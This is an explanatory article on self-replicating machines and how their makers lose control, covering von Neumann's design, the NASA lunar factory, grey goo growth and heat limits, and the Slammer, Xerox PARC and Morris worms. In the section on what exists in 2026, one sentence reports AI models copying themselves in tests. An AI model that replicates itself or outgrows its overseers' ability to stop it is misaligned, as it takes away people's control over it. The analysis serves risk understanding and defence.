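# Loss of control over self-replicating machines, and the delegation of creation and judgement to simple programs

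## What a self-replicating machine is and what it means to lose control of one

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s, and others have since applied it to lunar factories, modular robots and software. Replicators are attractive because a small investment can grow into a very large one, as every copy adds to the capacity for making more. This also creates a control problem that ordinary machines do not have. The maker of a replicator is responsible for all the copies that the replicators make, but cannot supervise each one, so many decisions are left to the program, including what to build, where to build it and when to stop.

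An important part of the definition is that the copies can make further copies. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, includes a plan for a "Fertility Test" in which a robot builds a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate must then do the same. Until the duplicate succeeds, the test has shown only that the first robot can assemble robots.

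### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann first pictured a robot floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against a list on its memory tape, throws it back if it doesn't match, and joins the matching parts together until it has built a second robot. He later moved the idea to a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, where he could analyse it with mathematical rigour.

In von Neumann's design, a self-replicating machine uses a single description twice. It follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description into that machine. Although the description is part of the machine, it therefore doesn't have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include another plan, and so on without end.

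The scheme has four parts. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, a design that carries the scheme over to software agents, lists them as a self-description, a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes. The copier duplicates a description symbol by symbol, without acting on it. The controller sets the other two to work in order:

1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. This new machine has an empty memory.
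2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which makes a second copy of the text.
3. The controller puts that copy into the new machine's memory, switches the new machine on and releases it.

So the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. The description has to cover only the machinery, because the copier duplicates the description itself, which avoids the endless regress. The order of the steps can vary. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version in which the controller first has two copies of the description made, then uses up one of them during building.

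Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, writes the scheme compactly, where *d*(X) is the description of a machine X. The constructor A turns a description into a machine: (A, *d*(X)) → X. The copier B turns a description into another description: (B, *d*(X)) → *d*(X). A combined machine D does both and joins the results: (D, *d*(X)) → (X, *d*(X)). X can be D itself, which gives (D, *d*(D)) → (D, *d*(D)), so D with its description produces another D with its description.

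Self-replication requires both construction and copying. A constructor with its own description will build another constructor, but the offspring has no description to work from, so it can't build another unless someone supplies one. A copier will duplicate any text, but the text plays no active part in the process, like a sheet of paper in a photocopier.

Doubrovinski also offers a test for telling the description apart from the machinery. Offspring inherit a change to the description, but if the parent's arm is bent, theirs still come out straight, because the constructor works from the description and ignores the parent's body. Repairing one unit therefore fixes only that unit. Rewriting its description also fixes its future descendants, but the offspring it has already released carry the old description and pass it on.

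### Closure

Every replicator, whether machine or animal, needs something from its surroundings, but how much it needs varies enormously. The NASA team illustrated one end of the range with a deliberately silly example, in which a row of industrial robots is finished except that each lacks a single fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. It has now "reproduced", although nearly all the complexity was already in the row.

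The team suggested measuring the difficulty of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. Von Neumann's grid machine might need about a million bits. The team estimated that its lunar factory, which would have to start from raw soil, would need no more than about a trillion bits.

Engineers discuss this as closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicator can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide it into matter closure (the system can work materials in every way its own construction requires), energy closure (it can generate enough power in the right form) and information closure (it can direct all the processes). A system that falls short on any of these needs outside help to reproduce. Even a fully closed system cannot run in isolation, which would break the laws of thermodynamics. It still takes in sunlight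 and ore, but it collects them itself.

Closure is difficult to achieve for parts because making a gear requires a gear-cutting machine, which has parts of its own, which may require further machines. According to Freitas and Zachary, closure is impossible if each part requires, on average, one or more new parts to produce it, because the list never ends. If the average, *m*, is below one, a design that starts from *N* parts grows to *N* + *mN* + *m*²*N* + …, which adds up to *N*/(1 − *m*). The design doubles in size at *m* = 0.5 and becomes ten times as large at *m* = 0.9. The factory must also make enough of every part, and make them fast enough. Human industry as a whole clearly achieves closure, since its machines are made by other machines in it, with people operating them, but Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

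### The lunar factory of 1980

The NASA study is still the most useful worked example, because its engineers had to specify what the machine would weigh and what it would mine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the study to a 1979 workshop, where a working group estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while 100 tons of self-replicating machinery would take less than 20. The following summer, four participants in a larger automation study formed their own team and drew up designs.

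The best-known design begins with a 100-ton "seed", very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. Over its first year on the Moon, robots unpack it into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt floor slabs. Mining robots, essentially modified front loaders, strip-mine a ring-shaped pit around the site. A chemical section separates the soil into minerals and extracts the elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section casts and laser-cuts parts from aluminium, magnesium, iron, steel and basalt, and an assembly section fits them together under a canopy of solar cells. The factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself. It could also switch to making oxygen, solar cells or metal stock for construction in orbit, among other things. The engineers called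 their figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

They did work out material closure in some detail. For each element they computed an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil the factory must process per kilogram of finished machine:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machine, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, assumed to be 0.93. An element that makes up 1% of the machine and 0.1% of the soil has a ratio of about 11. The element that is scarcest relative to need sets the ratio for the whole factory. A machine with the 84 elements of American industry reached full closure only at a ratio of 2,984, while the lunar design, with 18 elements, reached it at 45. All the versions passed 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14, so most of the soil is processed to supply the last tenth. More recent proposals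 follow the same logic. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a 20-tonne lunar module that uses common rock-forming minerals and needs some asteroid material to close the cycle completely.

The team advised stopping at 90 to 95% and shipping the rest from Earth. These imports, which they called "vitamins", would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. People might also supply information. The factory could run by itself, have people supervise its computer, or be operated remotely from Earth.

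The case for vitamins was economic, but they also give the supplier some control over the population's growth. Suppose each new factory needs 5 tons of imports and Earth sends 50 tons a year. Then at most ten new factories can be built each year, however many already exist. Growth becomes linear instead of exponential, at a rate people choose, and it stops when the shipments and any stockpile run out. Stopping the shipments does not shut down factories that are already running, unless they need imported spares, and it prevents new ones only while nobody else, including the factories, can make the missing part.

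NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan.

### Four things to control, and two levels

A maker may want to control how fast copies appear, how many there are, what each one does, and where they go. The NASA team listed similar questions as unsettled: when a system should produce offspring, how many it should produce, where to site them, when to turn a machine off, and what to do with outmoded machines.

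Controlling one of these does not mean controlling the others. Rationing microchips limits the number of lunar factories but does not stop a factory from digging in the wrong place. A fence limits where the machines go, but they may still multiply inside it until they jam. Speed matters even when the final number is firmly capped, because if copies appear faster than people can inspect them, some will go uninspected.

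The people responsible for a population of self-replicating machines have lost control of it when they can no longer stop, limit or correct it without unacceptable harm or expense. Losing any one of these abilities is enough. The definition mentions harm and expense because some drastic remedy nearly always exists. A firm can rid its network of a self-copying program by scrapping every computer it owns, but few people would call that being in control.

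The definition refers to the population, meaning all the copies together, because a population can go wrong while every unit works exactly as built. In one of the NASA growth plans, each factory builds three replicas and then turns to useful production. The plan ends after three generations, with 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The last 27 must not build replicas, so the instructions need a count of generations as well as the rule to build three replicas. If a designer left out the count, each factory would still build three replicas and then start production, and an inspector would find that any one of them met its specification. But the population would keep growing, reaching 88,573 factories after ten generations if the ground and ore held out.

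Testing a unit and certifying the design, the usual ways of making machines safe, would miss this fault because it lies in a number that can't be observed in any single factory. The NASA team thought it could manage a field of large factories, since a signal from Earth could cut the power to each. It was much less confident about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, whose multiplication might be hard to stop once a large population had formed.

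### What exists in 2026

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without a person's help, have spread in the wild since the 1980s, and AI models copied themselves in tests in 2025 and 2026. Replication is easier for software because much of the closure problem disappears. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) illustrates this with Tierra, a virtual computer for which the researcher Ray wrote a self-replicating program. The virtual computer does most of the constructor's job: it allocates the memory, decodes the instructions and schedules the work. A network of real computers is about as close as anyone has come to von Neumann's sea of free parts. It also shows a limit to the argument about vitamins, because dependence gives a supplier control only if the supplier can withhold what the replicator needs. A worm depends on people for its hardware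 and electricity, but the owners supply these to every program on the machine and cannot easily refuse them to the worm alone.

Physical replication is at a much earlier stage. Simple models date from the 1950s, among them Penrose's wooden blocks and Jacobson's model trains, and they too worked only in surroundings made for them. In the best recent demonstration, *Robotic Budding* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Columbia University built robots out of identical modules, each with two motors, a battery, a small computer and docking magnets. A parent of five modules collected five loose ones, which folded into a second body of the same shape and broke away. A three-module design did the same. However, a human operator steered the parent as it collected the modules, and the team reports one success for each body shape. Nobody has yet tested whether an offspring can make another, so the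 robots have not passed the Fertility Test. Because they copy themselves from ready-made modules, they are also closer to the robot with the fuse than to the lunar factory.

In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, under the slogan "robots build robots". *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. *Роботы делают роботов* (mixnews.lv, 2026) notes that people still work there and that the company has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone. This is automation in which robots help make more robots but do not build the plant itself.

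Self-replication has gone further in living material. TRT World's *No cause for concern* describes the "xenobots" of 2021, millimetre-sized clusters of frog cells that swim around a dish and sweep loose cells into piles, which grow into new clusters. The line reached great-great-grandchildren with a body shape found by a computer search. The whole population stayed in a laboratory, where the researchers could easily destroy it.

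As of December 2026, nobody has demonstrated a physical machine that sustains itself on raw materials in the open and multiplies without human help. "Grey goo", the scenario in which microscopic replicators consume the living world, is still a thought experiment. Knowledge of real replicator populations therefore comes from software and biology, and for metal machines there are only designs and calculations.

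## How fast replicators grow and how little time that leaves to respond

In the simplest case every replicator makes copies at a steady rate, nothing removes them and nothing runs short. The population then doubles over and over in equal times. If it starts at *N*₀ and its doubling time is *T*, its size after a time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), a book about machines that build things atom by atom, gives a well-known illustration, which Freitas and Merkle reprint. A replicator of about a billion atoms floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. After ten hours the first replicator alone would have made 36 copies, but because the copies also copy themselves, there would be 2³⁶ replicators, or more than 68 billion. In less than a day they would weigh a ton.

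Most of this growth comes at the end. The last doubling adds as many units as all the earlier ones together. Ten doublings before the end, the population is about a thousandth of its final size, so the problem still looks small.

### The response window

Suppose that people notice the population at size *N*d and that it becomes unmanageable at size *N*L. That limit may be the point at which the replicators have used everything up, or a much earlier point beyond which removing them would cost too much. There are log₂(*N*L/*N*d) doublings in between, and each takes a time *T*. People also need some time *D* to work out what they are looking at, agree on a response and carry it out. What is left is the response window:

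*W* = *T* × log₂(*N*L/*N*d) − *D*

If *W* is negative, the population reaches the limit before anyone has acted.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) provides figures for a worked example. A single replicator of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg multiplies to a total mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg in about 109 doublings. The table shows the time left at various points, before subtracting any delay. The 69-second doubling time follows from Freitas's fastest plausible design, and the 1,000-second doubling time is Drexler's.

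| Mass when noticed | Doublings left | Time left if *T* = 69 seconds | Time left if *T* = 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 60 | 69 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 tonne | 40 | 46 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 million tonnes | 20 | 23 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| A thousandth of the final mass | 10 | 12 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Half the final mass | 1 | 69 seconds | 17 minutes |

Better detection adds little time to respond. A detector that can find a gram of replicators instead of a tonne is a million times more sensitive, but it gives only 20 more doublings of warning, or 23 minutes in the fast case. The doubling time matters far more, because the time available is proportional to it. The lunar factory in the 1980 NASA study would have taken a year to copy itself, so ten doublings of warning would have given its operators ten years.

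Delay is just as harmful. A population that doubles every 69 seconds will double 52 times during an hour spent deciding, and if it is noticed at one tonne, it has only 40 doublings left.

### Grey goo

Freitas was quantifying a scenario from Drexler's book. Drexler had warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could blow about like pollen, multiply quickly and turn the living world to dust "in a matter of days". He called this the "gray goo problem" to suggest that replicators could outcompete living things without being valuable. He argued by analogy that machines built from better parts than cells might outcompete cells, just as transistor computers soon beat vacuum-tube computers because their devices were better.

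To estimate how fast replicators could grow, Freitas assumed that they would feed on living matter, because it supplies both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and is 23% carbon, so machines built mostly of carbon could reach a final mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The smallest machine he thought plausible has two assembly arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms, and copies itself in about 100 seconds. He also considered a copying time of one second, but thought it probably unachievable because the arms would have to move a hundred times faster, with far more waste heat and more errors.

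If copying speed is the only obstacle, replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds would convert the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Replicators that copy themselves in one second would take 76 seconds. These times assume that each component starts work before the rest of the copy is ready. The population then grows continuously, by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in each copying time, and doubles in 69% of that time. If every copy has to be complete before it starts work, the conversion takes 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, or about three hours.

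Freitas then considered the obstacles one by one, including the need for replicators to reach their food. Small replicators without strong propulsion travel no faster than the wind, about 10 metres per second, so they need nearly a month to cover the Earth from a single release site. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites, to six hours for 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes for a million. He concluded that dispersal alone does not rule out a very fast conversion. This is true of an attack in which somebody distributes a million starting colonies, but replicators released by accident from one laboratory would still need nearly a month, unless they can travel faster than the wind.

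Scarce elements also slow replicators down, for the same reason that they set the lunar factory's extraction ratio. The molecular machine designs that existed in 2000 were up to 8% sulphur, while the human body, which Freitas uses as a stand-in for living matter, is about 0.2% sulphur. A replicator that had to gather its sulphur from living matter might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. This would lengthen a two-hour copying time to only about three and a half days, and a designer could look for a recipe with less sulphur.

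Waste heat is a much tighter limit. The Earth sheds extra heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Choosing a maximum temperature therefore fixes how much heat the replicators can release per second, and so how much they can build per second. For a maximum temperature θ, the last doubling takes at least

*t*last = *E* / (4π*r*²εσθ⁴ − *P*sun)

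where *E* is the heat that the last doubling releases, *r* is the Earth's radius, ε is how readily its surface emits heat (0.97 here), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *P*sun is the heat arriving from the Sun. Freitas took the cost of building as 100 megajoules per kilogram. At that cost, replicators that add only about 4°C to global temperatures, roughly the level he thought climate scientists would notice at once, need about 20 months.

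If the replicators let the average temperature rise to 27°C, they grow exponentially until they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. After that they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas estimated that the last 17 doublings take about seven months. He concluded that slow replicators leave plenty of time to respond and fast ones can be detected by their heat, so in every case he examined, vigilant monitoring would find them early enough for an effective defence.

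### Whether early detection is enough

The programmer Hal Finney welcomed Freitas's numbers but doubted his conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply posted to a mailing list in May 2000, he pointed out that the 20 months apply only to replicators that limit their own growth to stay hidden. He found this absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature. He was right that 4°C of warming is not a physical limit. In Freitas's table, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling could take about 12 days if the Earth warmed to the boiling point of water, which would itself kill most living things.

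Finney also thought 100 megajoules was too high. Freitas took the figure from an estimate for systems in which saving energy is not a priority, but a replicator that must avoid giving off heat would need to save energy. Green plants already use only about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. At the theoretical best, 0.1 megajoules, the heat limit means the last doubling would take nearly three hours at 27°C, or about 17 minutes at boiling point. The whole process would take hours, which is still far too little time for a committee to respond. Finney said it would take minutes, perhaps 76 seconds, but the 76 seconds come from the calculation that ignores heat and assumes one-second copying.

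The 20-month figure also depends on how Freitas counted the heat. His table works out to 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter, but he defines that energy per kilogram of finished machine and expects less than a quarter of the matter to become machines. Counting only the machines gives about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to his estimate of all the chemical energy in the biosphere, and shortens the time from 20 months to between four and five.

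He is right that faster replicators are easier to detect, but they also leave less time to respond. With a copying time of 100 seconds, one tonne of them would give off about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station, and infrared satellites could plausibly spot that if it were all in one place. If the copying time is halved, each kilogram gives off twice the heat, so people notice the population one doubling earlier. But each doubling also takes half as long. If 40 doublings would have remained after detection, there are now 41 at half the length, and the time left falls by almost half.

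The model leaves two periods in which to respond. In the first, the replicators grow from one tonne to 50 million tonnes, which takes about 26 doublings, or half an hour, if they can spread fast enough. After that the heat limit slows them down, and weeks or months may remain in which to save most of the living world. But by then the task is to destroy 50 million tonnes of microscopic machines instead of one tonne. The model implies that the replicators can be detected early if somebody is watching all the time, but not that there will be a chance to act while the population is small.

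In Freitas's "gray dust" case, the replicators float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. Instruments would detect a 1% dimming of the Sun after 1.85 days, and 3.5 hours later the machines would block the sky completely. He suggested that better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of the blocking mass. Such monitors would be a million times more sensitive, but they would extend the warning only from 3.5 hours to about 14. As a remedy, he proposed that swarms of non-replicating machines carry an extremely fine net through the whole atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours, which is longer than even the extended warning.

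The sweep could still work because the dust stops growing exponentially once it blocks the light, but only if the defensive machines are ready beforehand. By Freitas's formula, a fleet that doesn't replicate can hold a population steady if the fleet's mass is at least *t*destroy/τ times the population's mass, where *t*destroy is the time one defender needs to find and disable one replicator and τ is the replicator's copying time. The required fleet therefore doubles whenever the population does. Freitas expected defenders to have the advantage because they can prepare in advance and concentrate on attacking, and because destroying a machine takes fewer resources than building one.

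Finney thought the paper took the hard part for granted. One of its proposed defences has 10²¹ tiny monitors entering every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Building them would take far more advanced technology than building a replicator less efficient than grass, so the replicator might well come first. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, considered such a shield too "outlandishly dangerous" to deploy. Finney has the stronger case, because the paper's calculations of growth and heat are much more solid than its account of the defence.

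None of this makes grey goo likely. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what a single tiny machine would need: the ability to move, a protective shell, complete blueprints, a computer to read them, and the means to digest miscellaneous chemicals and build with the results. The Center saw no risk of anyone making such a machine by accident, but it didn't rule out someone making one on purpose. Drexler later argued that nobody needs to build such machines.

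### When growth is slower than exponential

Exponential growth needs conditions that seldom last. Freitas and Merkle list plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere for waste and products to go, room for new units, and a low death rate. When one of these conditions fails, growth is no longer exponential, and the time left to respond changes.

Factories that stay where they were built soon run out of room. A square factory cannot add another copy once it has neighbours on all four sides. Only the factories at the edge of the settlement can still build, and the edge grows much more slowly than the area inside it. Freitas and Merkle give one layout, from Taneja and Walsh, that has 2*n*² − 6*n* + 8 factories after *n* generations. At the fourth generation there are 16 factories, the same as with doubling. By the twentieth there are 688, while doubling would have given 1,048,576.

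The time left to respond depends heavily on how the population grows. If it grows with the square of time, it reaches a thousandth of its final size after about 3% of the total time, leaving 97%. In Freitas's exponential case, about 9% of the time is left when the population reaches a thousandth of its final size.

In three dimensions the equivalent is cubic growth. Drexler used it to argue that even expanding into space wouldn't remove the limits to growth, because a frontier can't expand faster than light and exponential growth eventually outruns cubic growth. But an edge doesn't always limit growth. Replicators that start from many separate places grow exponentially until their territories meet, and those that can send copies anywhere at once have no edge to limit them.

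When the energy supply is fixed, the replicators' total mass grows linearly. Once the grey dust forms a complete layer, additional machines only shade others, so total production stays at about 140,000 tonnes per second until the carbon runs out about 72 days later. Freitas also considered replicators made of common rock minerals and powered by sunlight on land. Even if they covered all the land from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things.

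The usual model for a population approaching a ceiling is the logistic equation:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *r* is the unhindered growth rate, equal to 0.69/*T*, and *K* is the largest population the surroundings can support. The population follows an S-shaped curve, and the ceiling barely slows growth at first. At 1% of *K* the population is still growing at 99% of its full rate per head, and at half of *K* the rate has fallen only by half. Getting from 1% to 50% of *K* takes 6.6 doubling times, against 5.6 with no ceiling. The ceiling therefore limits how bad the outcome can be, but adds only about one doubling time in which to prevent it.

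### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, is a very fast replicator whose spread in the wild has been measured. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix the previous July, but many owners had not installed it. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

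Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked the Slammer worm in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by recording the packets that reached monitored blocks of addresses, including one unused network, and scaling up. In the first minute, the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second), a rate of about seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase, per minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The team counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher.

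Slammer's doubling time follows roughly from its design. An average copy sent about 4,000 packets a second to random addresses, out of some 4.3 billion possible ones. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among them, a copy would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The Code Red worm of 2001 also tried random addresses and infected far more machines, over 359,000, but its doubling time was 37 minutes. It had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could infect a machine, while Slammer could send itself without waiting for a reply.

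Growth soon slowed because the worm's copies were competing for bandwidth, not because anyone intervened. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, reports that for about the first 40 seconds the worm followed a logistic curve, the standard model for random scanning. On that curve, it would have gone from one machine to 90% of its victims in under three minutes. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that copies on the same network shared one connection, so each new copy added less than the one before, and some networks failed under the load. After about three minutes the worm peaked at 55 million packets a second, limited by network capacity while there were still machines left to infect.

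Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's packets. This reduced the traffic but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Suppose someone had noticed the worm at 1% of its final size, about 750 machines. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, the remaining 6.6 doublings take 56 seconds, and even with the slowdown from congestion, operators would have had only minutes. An hour's delay would have been too long even if they had noticed the very first infected machine. For Code Red, the same 6.6 doublings take about four hours, so an hour's delay would have left about three hours to respond.

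Defenders could hardly have noticed the first infected machine anyway. Moore added on a network operators' mailing list that if the worm started on a slow home connection, it might have needed up to an hour to find its second victim. Even with that extra time, he doubted that anyone would have found its few packets suspicious among the ordinary scanning that goes on constantly.

A presentation by CAIDA, the internet research group to which Moore belonged, gives the reaction times needed against a worm that tries ten addresses a second. To keep it below 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, defenders must block each infected machine within 25 minutes, or block packets that match the worm's code within three hours. Slammer was about 400 times faster. Dividing the times by 400 leaves four seconds to block each infected machine or 27 seconds to block matching packets, and shortens the day to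 less than four minutes.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might be too slow to stop a machine, and they were too slow to stop Slammer. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, which means letting another program decide what to block. Slammer would have been easy for such a program to block, because its packets were simple to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few important services needed. If the worm had used the port for web pages or for looking up internet addresses, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm did.

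## How harmless copies add up to harm

The Slammer worm disrupted networks because tens of thousands of copies were sending packets at once, although it contained no instructions to delete files or damage computers. Many replicators can do harm this way. Each copy uses a small amount of something that others also need, such as processor time, network capacity or raw material, and the services that depend on it fail when the copies together use all of it.

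### Why a test of one copy says little

If the capacity is *C* and each copy uses an amount *s*, there is room for *C*/*s* copies. A test of one copy can measure *s* quite accurately, but not the number of copies there will be, which depends on how fast they spread, how many machines they can reach and how soon people remove them. A program that uses a thousandth of a computer's processor time would pass any reasonable test, but a thousand copies would use all of it. Reducing *s* to a tenth makes room for ten times as many copies, but if the population keeps doubling, the capacity runs out only 3.3 doublings later.

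Service gets worse well before the capacity runs out. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and wait their turn, the average time to finish a job is

*T* = *S* / (1 − *ρ*)

Here *S* is the time the job would take on an idle machine, and *ρ* is the fraction of the capacity in use. Suppose each copy uses 1% of the capacity. The first copy makes other jobs take about 1% longer, which nobody will notice. With 98 copies running, jobs take 50 times as long as they would on an idle machine, and the 99th copy raises that to 100 times. The 99th copy is identical to the first, so examining it would not reveal why it slows other jobs so much more. The difference comes entirely from the 98 copies already running.

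The same reasoning applies to physical machines. In Freitas's "gray dust" scenario, each floating replicator casts a negligible shadow, but together they block out the Sun.

### The Xerox PARC worm

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many of them ran a memory test overnight because nobody was using them. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (1982) describes Shoch and Hupp's attempt to use these idle machines as if they were one large computer.

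Shoch and Hupp's worm was a program spread over several machines, with a "segment" on each. Every segment carried a number giving the worm's intended size, and the segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, perhaps because its machine had crashed or a user had reclaimed it, the others made one segment responsible for finding a replacement. That segment tried network addresses in order until a machine replied that it was idle, requested a restart over the network, and sent the machine a copy of the program. Shoch and Hupp used worms to run an alarm clock that telephoned people, to produce animations and to test the network's hardware.

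Shoch and Hupp took care to make each segment harmless. Users sometimes left a disk in an idle machine, and the two considered writing on it "a profoundly antisocial act", so they left out the software needed to operate a disk. They never found a worm trying to write to a disk. A worm also couldn't take over a busy machine, because an Alto would restart over the network only if the program already running on it accepted the request.

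One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise its control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the test ran briefly before the worm loaded a copy of itself onto the machine, and that copy promptly crashed. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly, but they did not confirm this.

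The limit on the worm's size didn't help, because it applied only to working segments. Each new segment crashed before it could report, so the worm stayed below its intended size and the surviving segments kept looking for more machines, with no limit on how many they could use up. An ordinary trial would not have revealed this flaw, because when copies work, the worm takes roughly as many machines as it has segments. A crashed Alto could not be reached over the network, so it stayed out of service until a person walked up to it, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

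Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program sent a packet that instructed every segment to stop, whatever it was doing. All worm activity ended, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The researchers could no longer limit the number of segments but could still stop them, because the surviving segments could receive the packet and the fault had not damaged the code that acted on it.

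They later found that worms could also grow without a corrupted copy. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network cable, and someone disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment stops receiving reports from the other, treats it as dead and starts a new segment on another machine on its own side of the break. When the repeater is reconnected, there are two complete worms on four machines, although both original segments followed their instructions correctly. A second break at the same point would not immediately double the number again, because each worm is now entirely on one side, but a break elsewhere might.

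A link that works in only one direction can have a similar effect. One segment receives all its reports and does nothing, while another misses some and recruits a replacement for a segment that is still running. Adjusting the waiting time only exchanges one problem for another. Some worms replaced a segment after a single lost packet, which produced surplus copies, while others reacted so slowly that they shrank and died out.

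Even when every segment worked correctly, the load could grow faster than the number of segments. Each of *n* segments sent its status to all the others, so one round of reports took *n*(*n* − 1) packets. A three-segment worm needed six packets, and a worm of 100 segments would have needed 9,900. Shoch and Hupp kept many worms to three or four machines and used several small worms when a job needed more.

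At the end of a network test, up to 120 machines had to fetch the memory test again from a shared server. The server could easily handle one machine, but 120 at once could overload it, and the simple restart procedure did not always recover from errors. The solution was to have each machine wait a more or less random time before restarting, which spread out the same amount of work.

Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept failing to receive reports now shut itself down, on the assumption that the fault was its own. They wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. Unlike the segments, it could take the size of the whole population into account. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until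 people stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which linked about 60,000 computers at the time. The worm attacked two common types of computer, Sun 3 and VAX machines running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It got in by exploiting flaws in two network programs, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password.

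The worm had no destructive payload (code that does something harmful besides spreading). Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it contained no code that would explicitly damage a system. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, likewise found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that it did not destroy data or try to. Each copy spent much of its time asleep, which left processor time for other programs and made the worm harder to notice.

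The combined load was still enough to make computers unusable. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives a timeline for the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. Its load average, roughly the number of jobs running or waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 about 32 minutes after infection, 7 after 52 minutes and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 runnable processes and nobody could use it. The worm also slowed some computers it could not infect, because its small loading program ran on other makes of machine and used their processor time.

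Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. MIT staff guessed that it had infected 10% of the 2,000 machines on their campus, and some reporters applied that percentage to the whole Internet, which produced the often-repeated figure of 6,000. Spafford estimated that it affected less than 5% of the machines on the Internet, or under 3,000.

Morris had foreseen the danger of repeat infections. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling in his criminal case, he wanted to keep the worm off computers that already had a copy, since several copies would slow a machine down and be easier to detect. The check worked like this:

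1. A newly started copy tried to connect to a particular port on its own machine, where an existing copy should be listening.
2. If it got an answer, the two copies exchanged identifying numbers and then random numbers, which determined which of them had to quit.
3. The losing copy set an internal flag that would make it exit later.

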